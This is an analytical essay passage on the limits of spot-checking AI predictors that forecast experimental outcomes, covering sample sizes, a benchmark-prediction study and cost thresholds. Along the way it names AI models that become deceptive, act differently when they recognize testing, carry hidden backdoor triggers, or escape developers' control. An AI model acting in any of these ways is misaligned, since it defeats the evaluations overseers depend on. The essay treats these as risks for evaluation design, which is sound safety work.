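Random checks measure a predictor's accuracy only on the kinds of experiment they were drawn from. A predictor could pass 300 checks on one family of models and still be wrong about every model trained by a new method, if none of the checks tested that method. Drawing the checks from all of a laboratory's decisions may not reveal the problem either. If 1% of those decisions involve the new method, 300 random checks will include about three of them on average, and there is a 5% chance that they include none. The predictor could be wrong every time about the new method and still have an overall error rate of only 1%.

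Bengio and colleagues assume that the causal mechanisms behind future events already govern similar past ones, as the laws of physics do. But a predictor can't forecast a model's honesty from the laws of physics. It has to use rougher patterns, such as which datasets have made models deceptive before, and these can fail under a new training method. As models become more capable, some may also recognize when researchers are testing them, so their behavior in tests may no longer predict their behavior in use.

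A team therefore has to start the checks again for each new kind of model. A few runs at that point can make predictions much more accurate. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tested BenchPress, a program that predicts a new model's benchmark scores from earlier models' scores and a few real results for the new one. Across 27 newly released models, the typical error was 9.20 with one real result, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Some of that drop may occur only because the calculation counts the real results as predictions with no error. Still, a few results from the new model helped more than adding more old models to the records.

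Five or ten results can improve a forecast, but they are too few to show that it is safe to rely on. If ten checks on a new kind of model find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 26%. In the dataset example, the team would therefore need to run the experiments on the new models until it had many more results.

### Rare and severe failures

Random checks help least when mistakes are most expensive. If a wrong choice costs *L* and a run costs *c*, skipping the run makes sense only when the error rate is below *c*/*L*. Showing that the rate is this low takes about 3*L*/*c* checks with no errors. Since each check costs *c*, a team that relies on checks alone must spend about 3*L*, three times the cost of one mistake, before it can justify skipping any runs.

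For the datasets, checking the forecasts costs about 300, which the team recovers after skipping some 60 experiments. But suppose the AI forecasts that a model has no backdoor, and a wrong answer would cost 100,000. The team would need 60,000 checks with no errors, at a total cost of 300,000, to save 5 on each experiment it then skipped. After 300 perfect checks, the error rate could still be 1%, and the expected loss from skipping an experiment could be as high as 1,000. The team should therefore run every experiment of this kind and skip only those where a wrong forecast would cost little.

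Running an experiment may not reveal a rare failure. A team would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behavior that occurs in one conversation in 10,000. A predictor might be more useful for choosing which conversations to run. If it could describe situations in which the failure is a hundred times as common, about 300 conversations in those situations would give the same chance.

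Such a search covers only the situations that the predictor generates or the team thinks of, and these may not include a backdoor's trigger. Some failures, such as a model escaping its developers' control, are also too dangerous to produce deliberately. Researchers would have to study these with weaker models or in isolated environments, then rely on a forecast of how the results carry over to the real system. They couldn't test that forecast directly, because doing so would mean running the dangerous experiment.
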